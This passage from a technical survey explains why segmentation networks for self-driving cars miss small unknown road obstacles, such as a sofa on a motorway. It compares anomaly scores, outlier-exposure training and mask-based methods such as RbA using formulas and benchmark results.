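Segmentation networks commonly compute features on a grid 8 or 16 times coarser than the image, so the sofa at 100 metres (46 by 18 pixels) would cover about 6 by 2 cells on the finer grid and 3 by 1 on the coarser one. Each cell's features also depend on a wide area around it, most of which is asphalt. In the training images, a small odd-looking patch in the middle of a lane was nearly always part of the road, such as a shadow, a marking or a manhole cover. Relying on the surroundings therefore lowers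 the training loss, but it can also make the network label a small unknown object as road.

The evidence for this cause is less direct than for the others. Dietterich and Guyer describe a related problem in whole images: when a picture contains both a familiar and a new object, the familiar one activates the usual features, the largest logit stays high and the new object goes undetected. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, but that is difficult when the detector can't recognise an object. Chan and colleagues found that all the methods they tested tended to perform poorly on small obstacles. Either context or the coarse grid alone could explain this.

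### Confidence far from the training data

A well-known theorem offers another explanation for overconfidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks that use ReLU, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input:

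f(x) = Vx + a

When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 1. With two classes whose logits are 2α and α, the top probability is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same row in V. Dividing all the logits by a constant only delays the effect.

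However, Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range. They therefore scaled up random noise until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a top probability above 95%. Normally trained networks can therefore be highly confident about meaningless images that a camera could in principle record.

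Unlike the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, a sofa on a motorway has ordinary pixel values and mostly familiar surroundings, and its features may well be weaker than a car's rather than enormously stronger. Their results on real photographs are also less extreme. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top class an average probability of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on classrooms. The last two figures are too high for images that belong to none of the classes, but they are far from certainty. The theorem proves that extreme confidence is possible far from the training data, but it covers only networks made of ReLU and similar piecewise-linear parts, which excludes the transformers in many recent vision systems. For the sofa, more ordinary causes are probably more important, above all missing features and the softmax.

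### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A blurred pixel at the edge of the kerb could belong to either of two known classes, and more training images will not settle which. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty about the sofa is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more relevant data. Detecting unknown objects requires estimating epistemic uncertainty.

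Shoeb and colleagues give the standard way to separate the two. It imagines many networks that all fit the training data D, each with its own weights θ, and splits the total uncertainty about a pixel's class Y:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; θ | x, D] + E[ H[Y | x, θ] ]

H is the entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The left side is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. The last term is the average of the networks' individual entropies, which measures ambiguity. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree and so indicates a lack of knowledge.

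If two networks both give road and sidewalk 50% each at the kerb, the total entropy is 0.69, the average entropy within the networks is also 0.69, and the disagreement is zero. For a pixel on the sofa, one network might give road 99% and wall 1%, while the other gives the reverse. The averaged probabilities are again 50% each, so the total is still 0.69. But the average within the networks is only 0.06, which leaves 0.64 for disagreement that a single network's entropy can't show.

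The method fails in a third case, where both networks give the sofa pixel 99% for "road". The disagreement is zero and the ambiguity is small, although neither network has learned anything about sofas. Both networks were trained on the same images and the same 19 classes, so they can make the same mistake, which the formula would not detect. Shoeb and colleagues add that the two kinds of uncertainty are often so strongly correlated in practice that they are hard to separate.

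### Scores from the outputs

The idea of flagging inputs with a low softmax probability is older than the research on road obstacles. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that it helped somewhat with unknown objects without solving the problem. Researchers have since proposed many other scores that need no retraining. Four of them are simple functions of the logits. With the signs arranged so that a higher score is more suspicious, the three pixels get these values:

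| Score | Formula | Road (12, 6, 5) | Sofa (5, −1, −2) | Kerb (8, 7.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max pₖ | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.475 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.693 |
| Maximum logit | −max zₖ | −12 | −5 | −8 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zₖ) | −12.0 | −5.0 | −8.6 |

Maximum softmax and entropy both rank the kerb as most suspicious and don't separate the sofa from the road. Maximum logit and energy rank the sofa first, then the kerb, then the road. Energy uses all the logits, but the largest usually dominates the sum, so the two scores are nearly equal unless several classes have similarly high logits. The general formula for energy is −T ln Σ exp(zₖ/T), with the temperature T set to 1 here.

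Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the maximum logit to how it handles similar classes. A pixel on a van may have high logits for both "car" and "truck", which lowers the probability of each. Its largest logit remains high, so the pixel is still treated as familiar.

Logits aren't directly comparable between classes, though. Suppose ordinary road pixels have a largest logit of 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, while poles average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary pole pixel with a logit of 6 would then look more suspicious than a sofa pixel labelled "road" with a logit of 7. The standardized maximum logit corrects for this by subtracting the mean μ of the predicted class and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

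(max zₖ − μ) / σ

The pole pixel now scores 0 and the sofa pixel −2.5, where lower is more suspicious. The full method also suppresses the scores along class boundaries and smooths them, which reduces false alarms at places like the kerb.

ODIN modifies maximum softmax in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme, and it changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. Temperature alone can't separate the road pixel from the sofa pixel, because the differences between logits are the same for both pixels and dividing by the same number keeps them the same. Any separation must come from the changes to the image, which are meant to affect known objects more strongly than unknown ones. Dietterich and Guyer did not observe this difference in their experiments. ODIN is also slow because it must compute how the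 output depends on every pixel. In Chan and colleagues' timings, it took 16.7 seconds per image, against 1.2 seconds for maximum softmax.

### Scores from repeated runs, features and gradients

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles are meant to measure disagreement between predictions for the same image. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run, so repeated runs give slightly different probabilities. An ensemble compares the probabilities from several networks with different starting weights. Chan and colleagues used mutual information as the anomaly score for both methods, and dropout took 19.7 seconds per image in their tests. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from this approach as long as the underlying features respond mainly to familiar things.

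The Mahalanobis distance skips the logits and uses the features themselves. For each known class c, it takes the mean μ꜀ and the covariance Σ꜀ of the training features, then measures how far a new pixel's features h are from the nearest class:

s = min over c of (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ꜀⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

The covariance sets the scale, so a gap of 3 counts as 9 along a direction in which the class has a variance of 1, but only as 1 where the variance is 9. Because the score doesn't depend on the softmax, it could flag an object for which every logit looks normal. But it also gives weight to features unrelated to novelty. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required examples of the unknown images, and directions chosen for one collection could worsen detection on another.

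Two other methods combine features with logits. ReAct limits each feature to a maximum value before the network computes its logits, so that a few unusually strong activations can't produce a confident answer. ViM measures the part of the features that the training data don't explain and turns it into an extra logit for a virtual "unknown" class. Zhao and colleagues warn that ReAct's limit can also reduce accuracy on known objects, which is a drawback in driving.

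Gradient scores measure how strongly the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss at a pixel. In PGN, the version Shoeb and colleagues include, a large gradient marks a pixel that fits none of the known classes well. Using gradients doesn't necessarily remove the softmax problem. A simple version would treat the network's top class as the correct label and compute the gradient at the last layer. For class k, that gradient is (pₖ − yₖ)h, where pₖ is the predicted probability, yₖ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the others, and h is the pixel's feature vector. The road and sofa pixels have the same probabilities, so their gradients could differ only through the features. If the sofa's features were weaker, its gradient would be smaller than the road's.

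### Results on roads

The early benchmark results for these scores were poor. The table lists AUPRC values on the two obstacle datasets. The values for ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance come from Chan and colleagues, and the rest come from Shoeb and colleagues.

| Score | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| ODIN | 21.2% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.9% | 55.0% |
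| PGN (gradients) | 16.5% | 69.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.9% | 36.8% |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 2.9% |

Dropout and the ensemble did worse than maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21, although they have a stronger theoretical basis and need more computation. The ensemble scored 1.1%, only slightly above the random level of 0.3%. At the most lenient matching threshold, it raised 3,758 false alarms in 327 images, compared with 1,494 for maximum softmax. A plausible explanation is that the ensemble's networks agreed on many obstacles and disagreed about unfamiliar road surfaces.

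These figures don't rank the scores fairly, because the underlying networks differ. Maximum softmax, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance used a network with a mean IoU of 90.3% on Cityscapes, while dropout used one with 80.3%. The dropout result also varies by source. Chan and colleagues report 3.7% on RoadObstacle21.

Every score in the table did better on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose streets and camera resemble those of Cityscapes. The gap was especially large for PGN, at 53 points. Chan and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance on RoadObstacle21 to domain shift. The method compares new features with statistics from Cityscapes, and an unfamiliar road surface is also far from those statistics.

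Mahalanobis distance performed differently on roads than in image classification. In Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 tests, its AUROC was 59.7%, compared with 88.3% for the maximum logit. In Chan and colleagues' road comparison, it beat maximum softmax on both datasets. Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same collection, so their unknown images closely resembled the known ones, while a box on a German street differs more obviously from asphalt. Chan and colleagues' comparison didn't include the maximum logit, so it doesn't show whether that score would have beaten the other two.

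### What a stronger encoder changes

Shoeb and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with a newer network. Its encoder, the part that computes the features, was DINOv2, a vision model that Meta pretrained on a large and varied set of unlabeled images. A smaller decoder used the features to predict the Cityscapes classes, with a mean IoU of 83%.

| Score with DINOv2 | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 mean F1 | LostAndFound AUPRC | LostAndFound mean F1 |
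|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 42.7% | 21.9% | 60.2% | 41.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 42.7% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 30.4% |

The maximum logit was clearly better on LostAndFound, as expected from the three-pixel example. On RoadObstacle21, the two scores had the same AUPRC to two decimal places. This may be an error in the published table, because such a close match is unlikely for scores that rank pixels differently, and their component scores do differ.

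Entropy shares the weakness of maximum softmax, so comparing the two across networks helps estimate what the encoder contributed. Entropy with DINOv2 scored 27 points higher than maximum softmax with the older network on RoadObstacle21, where domain shift is considerable, but only 7 points higher on LostAndFound, where it is slight. This pattern suggests that much of the improvement came from coping with unfamiliar roads, snow and light, and less from recognising that an object is new. Better segmentation of the known classes doesn't explain the improvement, because the older network had the higher mean IoU on Cityscapes. The comparison is rough because the decoder and the score changed along with the encoder.

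Even the better result would be unusable in a car. With DINOv2, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 4.26% on RoadObstacle21, so detecting 95% of obstacle pixels would also mean wrongly flagging about 34,500 road pixels per image. Only about 6% of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle.

Researchers disagree about how far better features can solve the problem. Pearce and colleagues, who are optimistic, fine-tuned a pretrained network on one of five image collections (satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers or bean leaves) and used the other four as unknown data. Entropy then reached a mean AUROC of 99.5%, and the features of known and unknown images hardly overlapped. But these collections look very different from one another, which makes unknown images easier to detect. Li and colleagues tested unknown images much closer to the known ones and conclude that larger models and more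 data don't remove the basic mismatch, because a classifier still learns only to separate its own classes.

Training on more varied classes seems to help a network detect unseen ones. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then tested both on ten classes that neither had seen. The AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 75.7% to 88.6% with the extra classes, even though it was computed over only the original ten in both cases. The unseen images still activated fewer features than the known ones, so the score still relied on the absence of familiar features. The choice of score also mattered, as the Mahalanobis distance reached only 58.8% on the same richer features.

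A network can also miss an unseen object because its pretrained encoder captures the object's new features poorly. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes consistent misses of this kind and proposes treating whatever the familiar features leave unexplained as a separate signal. DINOv2 was probably trained on many images of sofas, so this failure is less likely for a sofa than for a piece of unusual machinery. But the final layer in Shoeb and colleagues' test was trained only on Cityscapes, so it could still give little weight to the features that distinguish a sofa from a wall.

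Pretraining also doesn't change how few pixels a distant object covers. DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and at the camera's original resolution the sofa at 100 metres would be about three patches wide and little more than one patch high.

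## Does training on stand-in unknown objects help?

Ordinary training never penalises a network for being confident about an object outside its classes, such as a sofa. Outlier exposure adds that penalty, using objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes as stand-ins for whatever a car might meet. Engineers hope the network will then also be unsure about other objects it has never seen.

The idea comes from image classification. According to Zhao and colleagues, Bevandić and colleagues made an early version for street scenes by pasting objects from ImageNet into driving images and training a network solely to tell the pasted pixels from the rest. A later version added the unknown-object output to an ordinary segmentation network, so one pass over the image produced both results.

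### From photo collection to street scene

Most methods now take their stand-ins from COCO or ADE20K, two collections of everyday photographs in which people have already outlined the objects. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a typical procedure in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*. They discard every COCO image that contains a Cityscapes class, such as a car or a person, or a kind of object that appears in their test sets. They then cut objects out of the remaining images, paste them into Cityscapes street scenes and label the pasted pixels as unknown. The surrounding pixels keep their Cityscapes labels, so a single image trains the network both to classify known classes and to detect unknown objects. Because the outlines already exist, the supply of training images is almost unlimited.

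Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, skipped the pasting. In each round of training, they mixed 297 whole COCO images in with the 2,975 Cityscapes images. This is the Maximized Entropy method that led the RoadObstacle21 results in 2021. Its loss has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · E[−ln p_y] + λ · E[−(1/19) Σₖ ln pₖ]

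The first average covers Cityscapes pixels and is the usual cross-entropy loss for the correct class y. The second covers stand-in pixels, which have no correct class, and is smallest when all 19 probabilities are equal. If the network assigns a stand-in pixel a 99% probability of being "road" and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other classes, the loss for that pixel is 7.10. With equal probabilities, it is ln 19, or 2.94. The weight λ balances the two averages, and Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk used 0.9 for their main network.

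Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the training also fixes the score that failed in the three-pixel example. There, the kerb had an entropy of 0.693 and the sofa only 0.025. If training had made the sofa's three probabilities equal, its entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10, and it would rank first. On LostAndFound, the AUPRC of softmax entropy rose from 46% to 76% and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%.

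### A second stage against false alarms

High entropy still occurs on ordinary road, so Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk group the flagged pixels into connected regions and describe each one with 83 numbers, including its size, its position, the mean and variance of its entropy, and the classes next to it. A logistic regression uses these numbers to estimate whether the region touches a real obstacle, and the system drops the regions that probably don't.

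At the preferred threshold, the retrained network produced 8,068 false alarms in 1,203 images and missed 191 obstacles. The second stage, a filter, cut the false alarms to 290 but also discarded 117 obstacles that the first stage had found, raising the number missed to 308.

The total of 598 errors is 52% below the best baseline's 1,242, but the stand-ins account for the smaller part of this improvement. Retraining with the stand-ins but no filter leaves 940 errors at the best acceptable threshold, while adding the filter to the original network leaves 714. The filter's results are probably too favourable, because the researchers tested it on one region at a time after fitting it to all the others from the same test set, and many LostAndFound frames are nearly identical.

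### One encoder, with and without stand-ins

In the RoadObstacle21 comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, the six methods with the highest AUPRC all trained on stand-in objects, but those methods also differ in their networks and anomaly scores. To isolate the effect of the stand-ins, Shoeb and colleagues retrained their DINOv2 network with the entropy loss and COCO stand-ins, without the second-stage filter.

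| Softmax entropy on DINOv2 | No stand-ins | COCO stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21, AUPRC | 42.7% | 81.5% |
| RoadObstacle21, FPR95 | 4.27% | 0.99% |
| RoadObstacle21, mean F1 | 15.0% | 38.9% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, AUPRC | 36.9% | 85.4% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, FPR95 | 14.86% | 1.15% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, mean F1 | 30.4% | 58.8% |

At 95% recall on RoadObstacle21, the amount of road wrongly flagged as an obstacle falls from about 34,600 pixels per image to 8,000. This is a large improvement, but about three in four flagged pixels would still be road.

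Some of the gain only makes up for the weakness of entropy as a score. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the maximum logit reached 60.2% on the same network without stand-ins, so switching scores would have achieved about half of the 49-point rise. On RoadObstacle21, the starting value of 42.7% is suspicious because the published table gives it for both scores, but the fall in FPR95 also suggests an improvement.

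The gain is also smaller when a method already scores higher without stand-ins. RbA, a mask-based method, had an AUPRC of 87.9% on RoadObstacle21 without stand-ins and 95.1% with them. Its FPR95 fell from 3.33% to 0.08%, which matters more for a car than the seven-point gain in AUPRC. In the main comparison, PixOOD, which uses no stand-ins, has the highest AUPRC on LostAndFound-NoKnown, at 85.1%.

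### Learning to abstain

Tian and colleagues object that training for high entropy can make a network less sure about everything, and they show examples in which Maximized Entropy flags trees and bushes. Their own method, PEBAL, gives the network a twentieth answer, which amounts to abstaining. In terms of probabilities, the loss at a known pixel is

−ln(p_y + p_abstain / a)

Probability placed on abstention counts only 1/a as much as probability placed on the right class. Earlier versions of this idea fixed a in advance, but PEBAL computes it for each pixel as the square of the energy over the known classes. The road pixel in the three-pixel example has an energy of −12, so a is 144 and putting all the probability on abstention gives a loss of ln 144, or 5.0. The sofa pixel has an energy of −5, so a is 25 and abstaining gives a loss of only 3.2.

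A second loss separates the energies of known and stand-in pixels by penalising known pixels above −12 and stand-in pixels below −6. The penalty is the square of the distance from the threshold. The kerb pixel, at −8.6, would incur a penalty of about 11, so training would tend to raise the network's logits there. Smaller terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and keep flagged areas rare.

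After training, the anomaly score is the energy, smoothed over nearby pixels. On LostAndFound, abstention with a fixed *a* reached an AUPRC of 72.7%, and the energy loss alone reached 70.2%. Together they reached 77.2%, and the smaller terms added another percentage point.

### Two estimates in one score

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, start from the different ways in which two kinds of detector fail. A classifier that separates known pixels from stand-ins has no reason to be right about an object unlike either. A density model, which estimates how common an input is among the training data, tends to rate some unknown objects as quite common. DenseHybrid combines the two:

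s(x) = ln P(out | x) − ln Σ exp(zₖ)

A small extra output, trained on stand-ins, estimates P(out | x). The sum of exponentials serves as the density, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The negative logarithm of this sum is the energy, so the score is the energy plus ln P(out | x). Suppose no stand-in resembled the sofa, and the extra output gives both the sofa and the road a 1% chance of being unknown. Since ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, the road scores −4.6 − 12 = −16.6 and the sofa scores −4.6 − 5 = −9.6, so the sofa still ranks as more suspicious.

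On validation images from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the extra output alone had an AUPRC of 42.9%, the density alone 60.5% and the combination 63.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the density, which Grcić and colleagues had also trained to be low on stand-ins. The method added only 2.8 milliseconds to a segmentation network that took 61. On LostAndFound, its AUPRC fell only moderately with distance, from 90.7% at 5 to 10 metres to 82.1% at 45 to 50 metres, the farthest range measured.

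DenseHybrid scores 87.1% on RoadObstacle21, apparently a big improvement over earlier methods. Some of the advantage may come from having seen more kinds of road, because for this test Grcić and colleagues trained the known classes on two further street-scene datasets, Vistas and WildDash2, as well as Cityscapes.

### A ratio on top of a frozen network

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, reason that a low density alone can't show that something is unknown, because rare views of known things have a low density too. They therefore compare two explanations of the same pixel:

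LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Suppose a strangely worn patch of asphalt and a sofa both have a p_in of 0.001, so they can't be distinguished by the density of known things alone. If p_out is 0.0001 for the asphalt and 0.01 for the sofa, the ratio of p_out to p_in is 0.1 for the asphalt and 10 for the sofa. Nobody can collect a true sample of everything unknown, so p_out has to be estimated from pasted stand-in objects.

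Their method, UEM, first trains a segmentation network on known classes, using DINOv2 features, and then freezes it. A small module reads the frozen features and learns two outputs, one for stand-ins and one for known pixels in general. The final score also uses the largest logit of the frozen network:

s(x) = ln p_out(x) − ln p_in(x) − max zₖ

With an ordinary classifier, the derivation starts from the logarithm of the highest softmax probability and drops the normalising term on the grounds that it doesn't affect the maximum. The term doesn't affect which class scores highest, but it varies between pixels, so dropping it changes the score. This is probably an improvement, because it replaces maximum softmax with the maximum logit.

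The formula closely resembles DenseHybrid's. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, UEM scored 94.4% on RoadObstacle21 and 81.0% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. But its encoder is much stronger than DenseHybrid's, so the difference between their scores doesn't show how much the ratio helps.

### The cost for known classes

Freezing the network is attractive because retraining it usually makes it slightly worse at its main task. In the DINOv2 experiment, mean IoU on Cityscapes fell by about two points. Shoeb and colleagues also measured losses of 1.6 points for Maximized Entropy and 2.5 for RbA. Tian and colleagues retrained only the last block of their network and lost between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Weaker networks may lose more. The main network of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk fell from 90% to 89%, but a lighter one fell from 80% to 76%.

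A car meets pedestrians and other cars on almost every trip and a sofa perhaps never, so even a small loss of accuracy on familiar classes could outweigh the benefit. The seriousness of the loss also depends on which classes it affects, since a two-point drop in the mean could be two points on each of the 19 classes or 38 points on "rider" alone. Another possible side effect, according to Zhao and colleagues, is a bias towards raising alarms, because stand-ins appear far more often in the training images than unknown objects do on real roads.

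Grcić and colleagues argue that the usual comparison misses most of the loss in segmentation accuracy, because it tests known classes on images without unknown objects. They used StreetHazards, a computer-generated dataset that labels both, and set the threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels. DenseHybrid's mean IoU was 63.0% in the ordinary test, but its open-IoU, which includes the detector's errors, was 45.8%. The maximum logit without stand-ins scored 65.0% and 41.2% on the same two measures. Training on stand-ins therefore lowered the score by two points in the ordinary test but raised it by 4.6 points when unknown objects were present.

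UEM avoids the loss entirely, as does a similar add-on module in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022). But such a module adds a second output that can contradict the segmentation map. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may flag a region where the map shows no object, and the planner then has to choose between them.

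### Is a stand-in still unknown?

Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object still counts as unknown once a model has trained on it. If the test objects resemble the stand-ins, a high score may only show that the network has learned COCO objects as a twentieth class. Removing exact matches doesn't settle this. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk acknowledge that their test data contain dogs and their stand-ins contain cats, which share some visual features. The worry about Fishyscapes Static also applies to training, since a network could learn to recognise pasted objects by their hard edges and wrong lighting.

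PEBAL's results seem to confirm both fears. On the Fishyscapes test images, its AUPRC was 92.4% for pasted objects and 44.2% for real ones. On RoadObstacle21, its AUPRC was 5.0%, less than a third of the score maximum softmax achieves with no extra training.

Other results, though, suggest that unfamiliar roads are a more likely cause than unfamiliar objects. On RoadObstacle21, PEBAL's regions covered the obstacles better than those of maximum softmax, with an average sIoU of 29.9% against 19.7%, and its FPR95 was lower. But on average only 7.6% of a region flagged by PEBAL lay on an obstacle, compared with 15.9% for maximum softmax. PEBAL apparently responded to many of the obstacles but gave even higher scores to parts of the road. In example images shown by Liu, Ding and colleagues, PEBAL flags ordinary surroundings in three scenes and misses the object in another. On LostAndFound, where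 domain shift is slight, PEBAL reached 78.3%.

Stand-ins and pasting don't generally lead to this failure either. Maximized Entropy also used COCO and scored 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, while DenseHybrid and UEM used pasted objects and scored higher. The obstacles in that dataset are real, so they have no pasted edges to detect.

### Which stand-ins, and how many?

Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of stand-ins affects detection. Two of the method papers include small experiments on it. The PEBAL figures come from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the comparison without stand-ins is a plain energy score on the same network.

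| Method | Stand-ins | Test images | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | None | LostAndFound | 46% |
| Maximized Entropy | Cityscapes void objects | LostAndFound | 17% |
| Maximized Entropy | COCO images | LostAndFound | 76% |
| Energy | None | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 16.1% |
| PEBAL | One COCO class | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 53.6% |
| PEBAL | 75% of COCO classes | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 57.9% |

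Training on void objects made detection much worse than using no stand-ins. The retrained network overfitted to Cityscapes, as predicted in the objection. It got better at finding void objects in Cityscapes images it hadn't trained on, but on LostAndFound its entropy rose on ordinary pixels as well as on obstacles.

Defenders of outlier exposure can reply that a broad enough set of stand-in objects teaches a general notion of an object, which Shoeb and colleagues call "objectness". A network that has seen suitcases, bananas and giraffes on asphalt may learn that anything with its own outline and texture isn't part of the road. COCO objects succeeded where void objects failed, which fits this reply.

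The PEBAL experiment fits it less well. A single class produced nearly all of the gain, and in some runs that class was an object unlikely to be found on a road, such as a dining table or a clock. Going from one class to about 60 added four points, roughly the spread between the six runs with different random choices. So the network is unlikely to have memorised the test objects or to have learned much from the variety of classes. Perhaps one class is enough to teach a network to lower its logits wherever the familiar features of road are missing. The network might also have learned to detect signs of pasting, since its AUPRC on pasted test objects was 85.8%, but that wouldn't explain the gain on real objects.

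Neither experiment varied the stand-in objects on RoadObstacle21, where unfamiliar roads make false alarms more likely. The test sets also contain few types of object, so a good result on them is only modest evidence that a method would detect other kinds of lost cargo.

### More realistic training scenes

If crude pasting is part of the problem, better images should help. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates whole street scenes with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text. A map of the semantic classes fixes the layout, and a prompt sets the weather and the type of place, such as a tunnel in the rain. A second module finds the drivable area and proposes a box whose size suits its distance from the camera. The image model then paints an object into the box to match its surroundings, and another model outlines the object to produce the label. The training set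 has 10,230 images with 93 kinds of object in six kinds of weather. The objects include sofas, so the sofa on the motorway would no longer be strictly unknown to a network trained on this set.

Liu, Li and colleagues retrained four existing methods on these scenes and tested each on four sets of real images. AUPRC rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons and fell in two, with an average gain of 2.9 points across all 16. The largest gain was 7.3 points, for Liu, Ding and colleagues' add-on module on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images.

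Other gains were small. For RbA on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, FPR95 fell from 3.97% to 3.52%. Because the objects fill so few pixels in that dataset, this would raise precision at 95% recall only from about 6% to 7%. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, and Tian and colleagues' runs on the same dataset varied by two to four points of AUPRC.

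One experiment used training sets of equal size to separate the effects of realism and variety. On RoadAnomaly21, replacing the older synthetic images with generated images of city streets in clear weather raised RbA's AUPRC from 89.4% to 90.2%. Including other places and weather raised it to 91.3%, so variety helped at least as much as realism.

On RoadObstacle21, RbA's AUPRC fell slightly, from 98.4% to 98.0%, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to the obstacles being smaller than those in their synthetic scenes. Their starting values also differ from those Shoeb and colleagues list. They report that the AUPRC of UNO, another mask-based method, rose from 80.1% to 84.4% with the synthetic scenes, but Shoeb and colleagues give 93.2% for UNO without them.

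## How do mask-based networks find regions that no known class claims?

RbA and UNO, two of the methods that Liu, Li and colleagues retrained on generated street scenes, build on Mask2Former. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced this network as a single design for tasks that had each needed a specialised one. It divides the image into regions and classifies each region as a whole. Mask2Former can leave a pixel outside every region, whereas a per-pixel network must divide all its probability among the known classes at every pixel.

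### A mask and a class from each query

The network starts with a fixed set of queries, 100 in the version that RbA uses. Each query is a list of 256 numbers that the network learns in training. The network then adapts the queries to each image by comparing them with the image's features. Masked attention limits each query's comparison to the region that the network predicted for that query in the previous step.

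Each adapted query aᵢ produces two outputs. One is a mask, which gives every pixel x a value between 0 and 1:

mᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ · F(x)))

F(x) stands for the features at that pixel. The other output is a set of probabilities pᵢ for the region as a whole, covering the 19 classes and a "no object" answer. To get the score of class k at a pixel, the network multiplies each query's class probability by its mask value and adds up the results:

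Lₖ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ(x)

During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled region, such as all the road pixels in an image, with the query that fits it best. A Cityscapes image has at most 19 such regions, so at least 81 of the 100 queries are left without a region and should output "no object".

The softmax makes probabilities add up to one for each query, not for each pixel. If no mask covers a sofa on the road, all 19 class scores are close to zero there. In ordinary use, the network would still assign the sofa the highest-scoring class, so it remains a closed-set model until someone adds an anomaly score.

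### Rejected by all

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) noticed in *RbA* that the queries specialise in particular classes. They trained Mask2Former on Cityscapes, ran it on another driving dataset and counted how often each query predicted each class with more than 98% confidence. For every class, one query made most of these predictions. They then measured how well that query segmented its class with all the others switched off. Accuracy barely changed for most classes and fell only for rare ones, such as train, truck and bus.

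Each specialist thus works roughly like a separate yes-or-no classifier for its class. Nayal and colleagues turn each class score into a rough probability with the tanh function, which maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1. If a pixel can belong to only one class, the probability that it belongs to none is

1 − Σₖ tanh(Lₖ(x))

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so they drop it:

RbA(x) = −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ(x))

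RbA stands for "rejected by all". Suppose the road query has a probability of 0.99 for "road", and its mask value is 0.98 at an ordinary road pixel. The class score is 0.97, so RbA is −tanh(0.97), or −0.75. At a pixel on the sofa, the road mask value drops to 0.09, which gives a "road" score of about 0.09. A wall query with a probability of 0.90 and a mask value of 0.10 gives a "wall" score of 0.09. RbA is then −2 · tanh(0.09), or −0.18, which is higher than at the road pixel, so the sofa pixel is more suspicious.

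| Pixel | Class scores | Maximum logit (−max Lₖ) | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Road 0.97 | −0.97 | −0.75 |
| Sofa | Road 0.09, wall 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| Kerb | Road 0.50, sidewalk 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.92 |

The maximum logit uses only the larger of the kerb's two class scores, so it ranks the kerb as more anomalous than the road. RbA adds both scores after applying tanh. Because tanh flattens high values, the kerb's two medium scores add up to more than the road's single high score, and RbA ranks the kerb as less anomalous. Weak scores from several classes also add up in cluttered backgrounds. Five class scores of 0.15 give an RbA of −0.74, about the same as ordinary road.

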